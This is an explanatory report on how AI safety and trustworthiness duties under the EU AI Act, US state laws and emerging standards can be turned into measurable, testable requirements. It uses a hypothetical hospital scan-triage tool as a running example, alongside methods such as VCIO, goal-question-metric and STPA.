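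The article also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias. This requirement is rather weak, because people can be aware of the tendency and still rely on the output too much. A supplier might satisfy it with a warning in the manual and a slide in the training course. A doctor could read the warning, agree with it, and still stop looking at unflagged scans by the end of a long shift, and the hospital would then catch none of the tool's 20 misses.

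The Act goes further for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though some police and border uses can be exempt. An inspector can check whether two people confirmed each match, but has no similar way to check whether a doctor remained aware of automation bias. To make Article 14 testable for the scan tool, a team would have to specify the behaviour it expects from doctors, such as catching a minimum share of the tool's misses.

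Article 4 places a further duty on providers and deployers of AI systems, whether or not the systems are high-risk. It used to require them to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy". The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act, requires them only to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, and states that they don't have to guarantee a particular level in any individual. The hospital must therefore do something to teach its doctors about the tool, but the Act doesn't require it to show that they learned anything.

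### Whether acceptable risk amounts to trustworthiness

The Act is meant to promote trustworthy AI, but it mostly regulates risk. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, argue that this conflates trustworthiness with the acceptability of risks. They begin with a European Commission white paper of 2020, which named lack of trust as a main factor holding back the use of AI and proposed an "ecosystem of trust". The idea of acceptable risk was central to the ethics guidelines that the Commission's expert group issued in 2019, was absent from the white paper, and returned in the Commission's draft law of 2021. The draft banned unacceptable risks, required the remaining risks of high-risk systems to be acceptable, and relied on assessments before sale to make those systems trustworthy, so in effect it treated a system as trustworthy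 if its risks were acceptable.

Laux and colleagues have several objections to this. The draft left most judgements about which risks are acceptable to developers, who want to sell the product, and gave no defined role to the people a system makes decisions about. A label awarded before sale also implies that trustworthiness is something a system either has or lacks, whereas they think developers and institutions have to keep earning it through controls, communication and accountability.

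Laux and colleagues also doubt that the strategy will produce trust. Studies find that people who trust the institutions managing a risk tend to find the risk more acceptable, but it is unclear which causes which. If trust comes first, citizens have to trust the Act before approval under it can reassure them. If acceptance comes first, what AI does in practice and how citizens see it will matter more than an expert's certificate. Their paper is about public services, where citizens often can't refuse to deal with the system, and mentions Dutch software that predicted welfare fraud in marginalised neighbourhoods. The argument is weaker for a product that customers can decline to buy.

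The best reply is that a law needs a definition inspectors can apply, and "trustworthy" in the Act is a legal term, narrower than the everyday word. Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree (2022), in *Legal Provocations for HCI in the Design and Development*, had already read the draft this way. They describe its notion of trustworthiness as risk management backed by law, and distinguish it from ethical ideas of trustworthiness and from trust as a personal attitude. Ho and Caals similarly treat the Act's requirements as "proxies of trustworthiness" within a wider system of regulators, providers and users. A proxy doesn't have to capture the whole concept. Laux and colleagues concede part of this, accepting that nobody can create trust on command and that signalling trustworthiness is a regulator's most promising option.

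The final Act partly answers the objection about time, because Article 9 requires providers to keep reviewing risks after sale. The objection about who judges is harder to answer. An outside body will assess the scan tool, which gives some protection, but Article 9 gives patients no say in how many missed bleeds are acceptable. A proxy can also still mislead people if officials advertise it as the thing it stands in for. A healthcare example from Ho and Caals supports the critics on this point, because people may not trust a clinic with thorough, up-to-date procedures if they doubt that the staff care about patients. Solaiman (2025), in *The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act and trust*, reports criticism that the Act's focus on reducing risk neglects such relationships.

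The reply therefore describes the law correctly but doesn't justify the Commission's promise that Europeans can trust AI. The hospital's supplier might judge 20 misses acceptable because doctors will read every scan anyway, and an assessor might agree. If a doctor then took the certificate as permission to stop reading unflagged scans, the hospital would exceed its limit. The certificate is evidence about the product, so the hospital also needs evidence about how doctors use the product.

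### When the duties start

The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them without changing the wording of Articles 9 and 14. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices.

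Sources give different dates for the EU's adoption of the regulation. The official text records Parliament's position on 16 June 2026 and the Council's decision on 29 June, and is dated 8 July, when the presidents of the two institutions signed it. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, instead gives 29 May 2026 as the adoption date.

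The hospital can't assume that all of the Act's duties will apply to its tool from August 2028. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where product laws already protect people at least as well as the Act does, and it may limit the Act's duties there, including those in Articles 9 and 14. The amended Act also exempts systems that were on the market before the start date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The tool the hospital has already bought may therefore remain exempt until the supplier significantly redesigns it. If the tool is intended for public authorities, the supplier and the hospital must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

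None of this is a good reason to wait. A missed bleed harms a patient just as much before the duty to prevent it starts in 2028, and the supplier must already comply with medical device law.

### The missing standards

The delay came partly from the lack of *harmonised standards*, the technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request to show how to comply with a law. If a provider follows a standard cited in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. Without standards, each provider must decide what "acceptable" or "effectively overseen" means, and an assessor may disagree.

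The European Commission asked for the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed the first deadline, April 2025, and then an extended one in August 2025. By October 2026, according to the European Parliament timeline, they had published one, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, already listed that standard, EN 18286, as published in July, so the month of publication is uncertain. The legal presumption doesn't apply until the Commission has reviewed the standard and had it cited in the Official Journal. A supplier should check for that citation before relying on the standard.

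A quality management standard concerns how a company organises its work. It can help a supplier run its tests consistently, but it doesn't set a limit on how many bleeds the tool may miss. The risk management standard, prEN 18228, was still a draft in July 2026 ("pr" marks a draft).

International standards can fill some of the gap. By July 2026 the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more, including a series on functional safety and guidance on human oversight. But following them doesn't guarantee compliance with the Act. The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001, a widely known standard for managing AI in an organisation, differs in its goals and definitions from the quality system the Act requires, and asked for a new European standard.

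Despite its title, "AI trustworthiness framework", prEN 18229 does not appear to offer a standard way to measure trust. Its three parts cover logging, transparency and human oversight. The contents of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the May 2026 draft of the logging part, cover which events a system should record, how long to keep the records and how to protect them, with no clause on measuring trust. The titles of the other two parts don't mention trust either, though the part on human oversight is the most likely to address overreliance. Trust is also not among the ten areas in which the Commission requested standards. The hospital will therefore have to design its own measures of trust and reliance, perhaps using data from the tool's logs.

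The logging draft counts "interference with fundamental rights" as harm, which ISO and IEC's general safety guide does not. The draft is narrower than the guide on damage to property or the environment, which it counts only when that damage can injure people or interfere with their rights. Under the draft, a tool that missed more bleeds in one ethnic group could count as harmful both through the injuries and through the discrimination, so a supplier following it should look for both.

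### Safety as one part of trustworthiness, or on its own

The expert group's guidelines divide the subject differently, into seven requirements: human control over the system, robustness and safety, privacy and data handling, openness about how the system works, fair treatment of different groups, effects on society and the environment, and accountability for the results.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations, has a similar list. It describes trustworthy AI as valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair with harmful bias managed. In both lists, safety is necessary but not sufficient. For example, a scan tool that found every bleed would still fail on privacy if its operator sold patients' scans to advertisers.

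Such lists help a team find harms it has overlooked. They help less in deciding how much risk is acceptable, because neither sets a limit for a particular product. NIST leaves organisations to decide how much risk they will tolerate. The European guidelines include questions for developers, such as whether they can measure if a system makes an "unacceptable amount of inaccurate predictions", but developers still have to choose that amount.

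Several American states have instead written laws about safety, which apply to the companies that build the most powerful AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. The Paypers, a news site, describes a similar law in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). From 1 January 2027, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers,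 starting in 2028.

These duties are easier to check than a requirement to be "trustworthy", since a developer either reported an incident within 72 hours or didn't, but they cover much less. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The scan tool's 20 misses a year would never reach that threshold because each involves one patient, and its supplier is probably not a developer that these laws cover. The laws also leave much of the judgement to the developer, which writes the framework it must follow. Illinois's audits should make it harder for a developer to publish a good framework and ignore it.

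The hospital could still borrow from the state laws by setting its own deadline for reporting a missed bleed to the supplier. It could also use the questions about privacy and fairness from the European and American lists, which a count of missed bleeds doesn't cover.

### Duties and evidence

This table lists evidence that a team could reasonably collect for each duty. In most cases, the law does not specify the exact form this evidence must take.

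| Duty | Who has it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep residual risk acceptable (AI Act, Article 9) | Provider | A list of hazards, an estimate of each risk, the measures taken, and reasons for accepting what remains |
| Test against thresholds set beforehand (Article 9) | Provider | A dated record of the metrics and thresholds, followed by the test results |
| Make human oversight possible (Article 14) | Provider, with some measures left to the deployer | Trials in which typical users interpret, override and stop the system |
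| Help overseers stay aware of automation bias (Article 14) | Provider | Warnings, interface design and training material; counts of how often users follow wrong output would be stronger |
| Support AI literacy (Article 4) | Provider and deployer | Records of training suited to the staff and the system |
| Publish a safety framework (California, New York) | Large developers of the most powerful models | The published document, and records showing that the developer follows it |
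| Report critical safety incidents (California, New York) | The same developers | Reports with the times of discovery and filing |
| Undergo independent audits (Illinois, from 2028) | The same kind of developer | An outside auditor's report each year |

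## Turning a principle into measurable criteria

Under the AI Act, a doctor should remain aware of automation bias, and NIST lists transparency as one of the things that make AI trustworthy. Nobody can check either of these until somebody decides what to measure and how much of it is enough. Philosophers, AI ethicists and software engineers have each developed a step-by-step method for deciding this, and the methods work well for different parts of the task.

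### From values to design requirements

*Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) distinguishes two steps. *Conceptualising* a value means settling what it is, mostly without regard to any particular product. *Specifying* it means translating it into requirements for one product in one setting. The first step is easy to skip because people assume they already agree on what the word means. In a health app, the requirements depend on what privacy means. If it means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If it means control, the app needs screens on which users decide who sees what, and a database that records their decisions. If it means that information goes only where people find it fitting, such as to their doctor but not to their employer, the designers must establish those norms before they build anything.

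Designers can specify a value using a *values hierarchy*, which has three levels: values, norms and design requirements. A norm is what respecting the value involves in a given context. *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, guidance from IoF2020, a European project on digital farming, uses autonomy as an example. One norm is that designers should not steer users' decisions. The design requirements for it include always showing the available options and setting out the pros and cons of each.

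A team can also work upwards from an existing requirement by asking why anyone wanted it. Suppose the supplier of the scan tool has promised to show a confidence percentage beside each result so that doctors can tell which results to doubt. If doctors never look at the percentage, the supplier has met the requirement without helping them do that.

The hierarchy ends with requirements and doesn't cover how to measure them or what score is good enough. Van de Poel treats testing as a separate phase.

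### From values to observables

The VCIO model continues down to things an assessor can record. It comes from the AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020). VDE, a German engineering association, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation, led the group. The letters stand for values, criteria, indicators and observables, and the group's table for transparency includes this chain:

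- The **value** is transparency.
- A **criterion** defines when a system fulfils or violates the value. Here it is disclosure of where the data sets came from.
- An **indicator** is a sign of whether the system meets the criterion, which people usually can't observe directly. Here it is whether the developer has documented the data's origin.
- An **observable** is what the assessor finds, on a graded scale. At the top, the developer logs all training and operating data and keeps track of versions. Lower down, an intermediary such as the data supplier keeps the logs. At the bottom, nobody controls or documents the data.

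Each level depends on the one below it, but nobody can deduce the lower levels from the higher ones. The group borrows the example of a lake where everyone wants good water quality, but people who drink the water and people who fish in it mean different things by that. Both can use phosphate as an indicator and still disagree about the right level, because a low level suits the drinkers better than the fish. Choosing an indicator or a threshold is therefore a value judgement, even when it looks like a technical detail.

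The advantage of VCIO is that outsiders can use it to compare products. The group proposed a label similar to an energy-efficiency label, with a rating for each of six values. The ratings cover both the system and the organisation around it, because process requirements alone invite what the group calls "fig leaf behaviour" by companies with large compliance departments.

The group admits that its tables are too rough for direct use. For example, one indicator is whether users can understand the system's explanations. A developer gets the top grade for testing the explanations with users, but the table has no minimum for how many users must understand them.

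### From goals to data

*Goal-question-metric* (GQM) addresses the different problem of organisations collecting numbers without knowing why. Basili and Weiss developed it for software projects. *The Goal/Question/Metric Method*, a practical guide, describes an earlier measurement programme that lacked a clear goal, had gaps in its data and that people found inefficient. Queen Mary University of London's *Measurement Frameworks and Standards* describes the method in three stages. Managers set a goal, refine it into questions that numbers can answer, and only then decide which data to collect.

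The University of Maryland's *Goal/Question/Metric Paradigm* lists five parts of a goal: an object of study, a focus, an environment, a point of view and a purpose. The hospital might study doctors and the tool together (object) to see how often they miss bleeds (focus). It would do this in its own scanning department (environment), on behalf of patients (point of view), to decide whether doctors need more training (purpose). It would then ask how many of the tool's misses the doctors catch and how many of its correct flags they dismiss. The hospital doesn't need to log how often doctors open the tool, because that wouldn't help answer either question.

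Briand, Morasca and Basili had seen few software measures survive into industrial use, so they extended the method in *An Operational Process for Goal-Driven Definition of Measures* (2002). They attribute the failures partly to people not stating what they expected to learn, not defining the attribute they were measuring, or never testing the measure against data. They replace the method's questions with hypotheses that data can refute. The hospital's hypothesis might be that doctors catch fewer of the tool's misses late in a shift. If the hospital finds no such drop, either tiredness matters less than it thought or the measure is poor.

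Van de Poel's hierarchy is the most useful of these methods when people disagree about what a word means or have forgotten why a requirement exists. VCIO is better for comparing several products on one scale, as a hospital does when choosing a supplier. GQM is best at keeping measurements few and tied to a decision, but it takes the goal as given, so a company could apply it correctly to the goal of making users dependent on its product.

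### A worked chain for the scan tool

Suppose the hospital starts from the principle that the doctor can tell when not to rely on the tool. This could mean that the doctor knows which kinds of bleed the tool tends to miss, that the tool displays a warning when its result is doubtful, or that the doctor finds the bleeds that the tool misses. The hospital could check the first with a quiz and the second by looking at the screen, but both could be true and the doctor could still overlook bleeds. The hospital chooses the third meaning because it directly affects the number of missed bleeds.

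A doctor who distrusted everything the tool produced might do well by that standard, so the hospital also requires doctors to act on correct flags. The two requirements share one budget:

missed bleeds = tool's misses that the doctor doesn't catch + correct flags that the doctor dismisses

The total must not exceed 15 a year, and the hospital allows 10 of the first kind and 5 of the second. Doctors must therefore catch at least half of the tool's 20 misses and dismiss no more than 5 of its 480 correct flags, about 1%. They could catch fewer of the misses if they never dismissed a correct flag, but the hospital doesn't want to depend on that. Other splits would also fit the budget, and the principle doesn't determine which one to choose.

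| Step | For the scan tool |
|---|---|
| Principle | The doctor can tell when not to rely on the tool |
| Criterion | Doctors read an unflagged scan as carefully as they would without the tool |
| Indicator | The share of the tool's misses that doctors catch |
| Observable | Doctors' reports on scans with a bleed that the tool didn't flag |
| Threshold | At least half |
| Test | Doctors read 100 such scans, mixed with normal ones, and catch at least 59 |

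The test uses old scans because real cases arrive too slowly. The tool misses only 20 bleeds a year at the hospital, and by the time the hospital has counted them, patients have been harmed. Collecting 100 scans with missed bleeds would take the hospital five years, so the supplier or other hospitals would have to contribute some. Doctors read these scans with the tool's output displayed. The test also includes many normal scans so that doctors can't assume an unflagged scan contains a bleed.

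The pass mark is 59 instead of 50 to make it unlikely that a department passes by luck. A department that really catches half of the tool's misses would score about 50 on average, and would reach 59 less than 5% of the time if the readings are independent of each other. Careful readers, who catch 80%, would almost always pass. But a department that catches 60%, which is good enough for the hospital's threshold, would fail more than a third of the time. A larger test would fail such departments less often.

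The hospital can check the second requirement without a special test, because there are 480 correct flags a year and its records show how many were dismissed.

### How a chain fails

A chain can be complete and still measure the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the intended concept. Briand and colleagues say it is key to the validity of an experiment and that few guidelines exist for achieving it. For example, some AI systems for detecting COVID-19 on X-rays scored high accuracy by exploiting irrelevant features of the images. The scores were correct, but they didn't measure the ability to recognise the disease.

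The hospital's test has a weakness too, because it may not show how doctors perform when they are tired. Doctors who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual, and bleeds that the tool misses are much more common in the test than on the ward. The hospital can check the test result against real cases. If doctors catch 80 of the 100 bleeds in the test but only 6 of the 20 that the tool misses in a year, the result is a poor guide to practice.

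A measure can also stop being valid once people aim for it. This is Goodhart's law, which *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2024), a case study of an audit at the drug company AstraZeneca, cites as a problem with using metrics in audits. Suppose the hospital notices that doctors who spend longer on unflagged scans catch more bleeds, and sets a minimum of 30 seconds per scan. Some doctors will leave the scan open while they write up the previous patient, so the average viewing time will rise but the number of missed bleeds will stay the same. Viewing time could still serve as an early warning if nobody's appraisal depended on it, but the hospital should judge success by the number of missed bleeds.

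The AstraZeneca study recommends that auditors include metrics, and reports that the most fruitful moments came when the company's experts and the outside auditors argued over different ways of measuring the same property. This observation comes from only one company, but it is plausible, since the people who use a measure every day probably know best how to game it.

Averaging scores causes a third kind of failure. *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) turns VCIO into a detailed specification with grades from A to G, which count as 0 to 6 points. An assessor averages the indicators to grade each criterion, then averages the criteria to grade the value, rounding both times. Some indicators are necessary conditions, and a G on one of these gives the whole criterion a G. No such rule applies when criteria are combined into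 a value, so high grades on other criteria can offset that G.

Transparency, for example, has four criteria in the specification. A product could get an A for documenting its data, an A for documenting how it operates, an A for accessibility and a G for intelligibility. The scores are 0, 0, 0 and 6, which average 1.5 and round to 2, so the product gets a C for transparency even though it fails completely on whether people can understand it. A buyer could avoid this by setting a minimum grade for every criterion. The specification allows this but sets no minimum itself.

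The same thing can happen with simple percentages. If the hospital scored doctors on all 500 bleeds together, a doctor who always deferred to the tool would get 96% even though they caught none of the tool's misses. The limit of 15 missed bleeds is also a total, so a hospital could meet it even if all 15 were in children. It should also count misses separately for the groups it is most worried about.

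### Rules written for people

The scan tool is a fairly easy case because people can count bleeds. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) covers harder ones, such as self-driving cars, drones and rescue robots. It came out of a workshop that a British research programme on autonomous systems held in September 2021.

One of their examples is Rule 163 of the UK Highway Code, which tells drivers who have overtaken to pull in again on the left "as soon as you can but do not cut in". Instructors teach learner drivers what this means, and the driving test checks that learners interpret such rules in much the same way. A car's software needs something more explicit, perhaps a minimum gap that depends on speed, and the Code doesn't supply one. Any figure the engineers choose is their own addition to a rule that leaves the gap to the driver's judgement.

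The workshop produced ten challenges of this kind. Two concern how to specify human behaviour and how a system should adapt to its users. Two more concern which standards suit systems whose functions evolve and how to revise a specification over time. Three are about making systems easy to verify, building in explanations from the start, and coping with incomplete specifications. The remaining three are about the social side of security, the real intent behind a requirement, and competing demands.

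Incompleteness is the easiest to underestimate. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a warehouse robot whose specification requires that it never hits a wall. Software trying to generate a controller from this specification would report that none could exist, because nobody had stated that walls don't move, and a moving wall could always hit the robot. People supply such assumptions without noticing. The hospital's chain also relies on some, including that the tool will keep missing about 20 bleeds a year. If a software update doubled the misses to 40, doctors who caught exactly half would meet their own threshold but leave 20 undetected, and the hospital would exceed its limit.

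The paper illustrates competing demands with a self-driving car in a market square where people wander across the road. The safest choice is to wait until the way is completely clear, but a car that creeps forward is more likely to get anywhere. The paper concludes that "optimal safety does not imply optimal trust", since people may not accept a system just because it follows the rules. The example shows a conflict between safety and performance more clearly than one between safety and trust, because the paper offers no evidence of how pedestrians or passengers would feel about either car.

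Trust matters more directly when developers revise a specification. If people lose trust in a perfectly safe system, its developers may still have to change how it behaves, and a change they make for another reason may lead people to trust them less.

For emergencies, Abeywickrama and colleagues want specifications to include social, legal, ethical, empathic and cultural (SLEEC) rules, and want designers to consider them from the start. They don't write any such rules themselves, but for the scan tool, an empathic rule might be that no patient sees a flag for bleeding in an online record before a doctor has spoken to them. A tester could check that with a yes or no, which suggests that at least some of these norms are easier to specify than they sound. It is much harder to write a yes-or-no rule for how much empathy a rescue robot should show to someone trapped under rubble.

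The paper is a roadmap by researchers in one national programme, so it is better evidence of the problems they faced than of how to solve them. The researchers deliberately left the formal writing of specifications for later.

### What later frameworks have achieved

Transparency has seen the most obvious progress. Standard P7001, from the engineering body IEEE, defines testable levels of transparency for each of five stakeholder groups, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023). A team can use the levels to assess a finished system or to set a requirement before building one. Chance and colleagues found that standards for fairness, cooperation and adaptability still needed work, and proposed that expert groups representing stakeholders fill the gaps for each application.

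Social principles are harder to turn into numbers. *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024), published by the UK's National Physical Laboratory, which specialises in measurement, sorts principles into technical ones such as robustness, socio-technical ones such as algorithmic fairness, and social ones such as accountability. It proposes metrics for only the first two groups. VCIO does offer checks for accountability, such as whether the institutions involved have divided their responsibilities in a contract, in another document, in conversation or not at all. An assessor can verify that a contract exists, but the contract doesn't show whether anyone will answer for a missed bleed.

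Even where a metric exists, somebody has to choose the threshold. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, points out that the right metric and threshold depend on the technology and its use, and that assessors can't treat the dimensions of trustworthiness as independent. VCIO leaves regulators and users to decide which grade is acceptable. *Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving* (2024) criticises VCIO for letting a product carry a label without a minimum score, and for not explaining well enough how its values were arrived at. The first criticism is a little harsh, because energy labels also rate inefficient fridges without banning them. But a buyer may take any label about trust as a sign of approval.

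*A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that consensus on metrics was still needed, and recommended agreeing on them separately for each use and regulating by sector. Radiologists, patients and medical device regulators could agree on the minimum share of a scan tool's misses that doctors should catch. The hospital could then compare its threshold of one half with a minimum set by others.

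## Writing and testing safety requirements

The hospital's limit of 15 missed bleeds a year covers a danger everyone had in mind when it bought the tool. There may be other dangers that nobody thought of, and a team can't write requirements for those until it finds them. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft European standard prEN 18228, adapts a process for finding such dangers from product safety. The draft is meant for providers and isn't yet in force, but a hospital can follow the same steps: intended purpose, foreseeable misuse, hazards, risk estimates, acceptability criteria, protective measures and residual risk.

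### Purpose and misuse

A statement of purpose should cover who uses the tool, on whom and in what conditions. For the scan tool it might be "to flag bleeding on head scans of adults in the emergency department, for a doctor who reads every scan". Each phrase limits what the evidence has to cover. The supplier doesn't need to test the tool on children's scans, for example, but then the hospital mustn't use it on children. CEN-CENELEC define performance as the ability to achieve the intended purpose and add that testers evaluate it in the context of use. A 4% miss rate measured in outpatient clinics would therefore be weak evidence of how the tool performs in an emergency department.

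According to the draft's notes, misuse can be unintentional, can involve any relevant type of user, and can come from interaction with other systems, including other AI. The hospital's team has already considered the doctor who stops reading unflagged scans. It should also consider the nurse who sees no flag and tells the family that all is well, and the report-writing program that turns a missing flag into the sentence "No bleeding seen".

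### Finding hazards with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards, preferably before a system is built. Many older methods start from the parts that might fail. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies STPA to a robot that assists with breast scans, explains that many safety problems now come from unsafe interactions between parts that all work correctly. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps.

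**1. Losses and hazards.** The people with a stake in the system list the losses they want to prevent. At the hospital, a patient might die or be disabled because treatment came too late (L-1), or suffer from treatment they didn't need (L-2). Analysts then look for states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions:

- H-1: The hospital stops investigating a patient who has a bleed (L-1).
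- H-2: A patient with a bleed waits too long for a diagnosis (L-1).
- H-3: The hospital treats a patient for a bleed they don't have (L-2).

The tool's failure to flag a bleed is a hazard in the ISO/IEC sense, but in STPA it is only a possible cause of a hazard. The STPA Handbook keeps individual components out of its list of hazards because naming one too early makes other causes easy to overlook. It also advises against using the word "unsafe" when describing a hazard, since the description is supposed to define what unsafe means.

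Analysts restate each hazard as a constraint that rules it out, such as "A patient with a bleed must receive a diagnosis within an hour". They can also write constraints for when prevention fails. For example, if the hospital sends home a patient with a bleed, somebody must find out and call the patient back.

**2. Control structure.** Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and what feedback each controller gets. The supplier controls the tool through updates, and managers control the department through staffing and rules. The tool influences the doctor through flags, and the doctor's report determines the treatment. The diagram can also show where feedback is missing. For example, the doctor may never hear that a patient sent home with a missed bleed later collapsed in another city.

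**3. Unsafe control actions.** Analysts check each control action for four ways it could cause a hazard. The table shows these checks for the tool's flag and the doctor's report.

| | The tool's flag | The doctor's report |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The tool doesn't flag a scan that shows a bleed | The doctor never reports on an unflagged scan |
| Given, but harmful | The tool flags a scan with no bleed | The doctor reports "no bleed" on a scan that shows one |
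| Wrong time or order | The flag appears after the doctor has signed the report | The doctor reports on all the flagged scans first, and an unflagged bleed waits for hours |
| Wrong duration | The flag disappears when the doctor opens another scan | The doctor stops reading after finding one bleed and overlooks a second |

According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), analysts at this stage don't yet ask what would cause the action or whether a safeguard exists. This makes it harder to dismiss an awkward possibility by saying that the doctor would notice.

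*From Silos to Systems* (2024) found that the step works for AI with few changes, although what counts as too late often depends more on the social setting than on technical timing. For example, a flag that takes ten minutes is too late if the doctor has just signed the report, but not if the doctor is busy elsewhere. The study also found unsafe actions in design work, such as a data team picking the wrong clinical variables, so the control structure should include the supplier's developers.

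**4. Scenarios.** Analysts now work out what could cause each unsafe action. A controller, human or machine, acts on its picture of the situation, which can be wrong. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft computer that disables a thruster in mid-air because its internal model wrongly shows the craft on the ground. At the hospital, a network fault might stop a scan from reaching the tool. The doctor's list would then show a blank instead of a flag, which the doctor could mistake for a negative result. Both the tool and the list would be working as designed. The resulting requirement, which a programmer can implement and a tester can check, is that the list must show "not analysed" beside any scan the tool hasn't processed.

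The table's entry about order leads to a requirement that the hospital's limit doesn't cover. If a bleed waits six hours because the tool didn't flag it, the doctor still finds it, so it doesn't count as missed, but the patient may be disabled by then. The hospital could require a doctor to read every unflagged scan within an hour of its arrival.

STPA finds ways for harm to happen without estimating how often they will. The team needs other evidence for that.

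### Estimating the risk and setting a limit

Risk depends on how severe the harm is as well as how often it happens, so a count of missed bleeds isn't enough to estimate it. If one missed bleed in three did lasting damage, 15 missed bleeds a year would leave five patients with lasting damage. Habli points out that risk also depends on things that are difficult to quantify, such as how people will use the tool. The estimate for the scan tool should therefore be a range, from 4 missed bleeds if doctors are careful to 20 if they defer to it completely.

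Somebody then has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The draft standard requires objective criteria but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It covers the criteria under management's duties, before the analysis, much as the AI Act requires providers to set test thresholds in advance. There are three common ways to set an acceptable risk level.

Under the principle of **as low as reasonably practicable**, the hospital keeps reducing the risk until the next reduction isn't worth its cost. British courts have traditionally required whoever creates the risk to show that a measure's cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit before refusing it. This keeps the hospital under pressure to improve, but an outsider can't tell whether it has met the principle without seeing which measures it considered and rejected. A rich hospital and a poor one may also accept different levels of risk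 for identical patients.

**No worse than the present system.** The benchmark is the 28 bleeds that a doctor misses without the tool. A doctor who always defers to the tool misses 20, which meets the requirement. But some patients are worse off, because the tool finds 24 bleeds that the doctor would have missed and misses 16 that the doctor would have found. The benchmark may also be a poor one. Habli warns that clinicians' past performance, taken out of context, may not suit new or unforeseen situations. If the 28 came from a year when the department was short of staff, for example, it would be too easy to beat.

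**An absolute cap** of 15 missed bleeds is easy to check and doesn't depend on how many were missed before. However, the hospital has to justify the number, and the cap gives a department with 14 missed bleeds no particular reason to get down to 5.

The hospital should probably combine them. It would stay under the cap and still adopt any improvement worth the cost. It would also compare results with the present system's for each group of patients, so that fewer missed bleeds in adults couldn't make up for more in the very old.

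### Protective measures and residual risk

If the risk is too high, the team looks for ways to reduce it. CEN-CENELEC's draft ranks these, and the AI Act likewise puts design first and information for users last. For the scan tool, the supplier could first retrain the model on the kinds of bleed it misses. The hospital could then arrange a second reading for patients at high risk, such as those on blood thinners. A warning to doctors comes last because it works only if they remember it.

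Safety measures can create new risks, so the team has to estimate the risks again after adding them. A more sensitive tool, for instance, would catch more bleeds but produce more false alarms, which take doctors away from other patients.

The draft also separates the criteria for each residual risk from those for the overall residual risk. Suppose the hospital allowed 15 missed bleeds a year and, under another requirement, 10 dangerously late diagnoses. It could meet both limits and still put 25 patients a year in danger, so whoever approves the system needs to see the total.

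### From a system limit to a requirement on the model

So far the requirements apply to the whole department, but the supplier's engineers need a target for the model. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) shows how a team can turn requirements for a whole system into requirements for a model. The team published the code, data and full safety argument for SMIRK, a car emergency brake that exists only in a simulator. When SMIRK's radar detects an object on a collision course, a machine-learning model checks the camera image to see whether the object is a pedestrian. A second model, the anomaly filter, rejects images that don't resemble the training data.

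The system requirement is that SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. A workshop identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian, and "ghost braking" when there isn't one. Ghost braking can be fatal and the driver can do almost nothing about it, whereas a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed. The team therefore required the model to recognise pedestrians whenever the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, and to reject input unlike its training data.

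The team added numerical limits to the requirements because "whenever" can't be tested. An engineering firm that hadn't developed the model led the tests, using 208,884 simulated images. The table lists the limits as they appear in the requirements.

| Requirement | Limit | Model alone | Model with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians recognised within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
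| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with no more than one miss, within 80 m | at least 99% | 99.87% | 97.7% |

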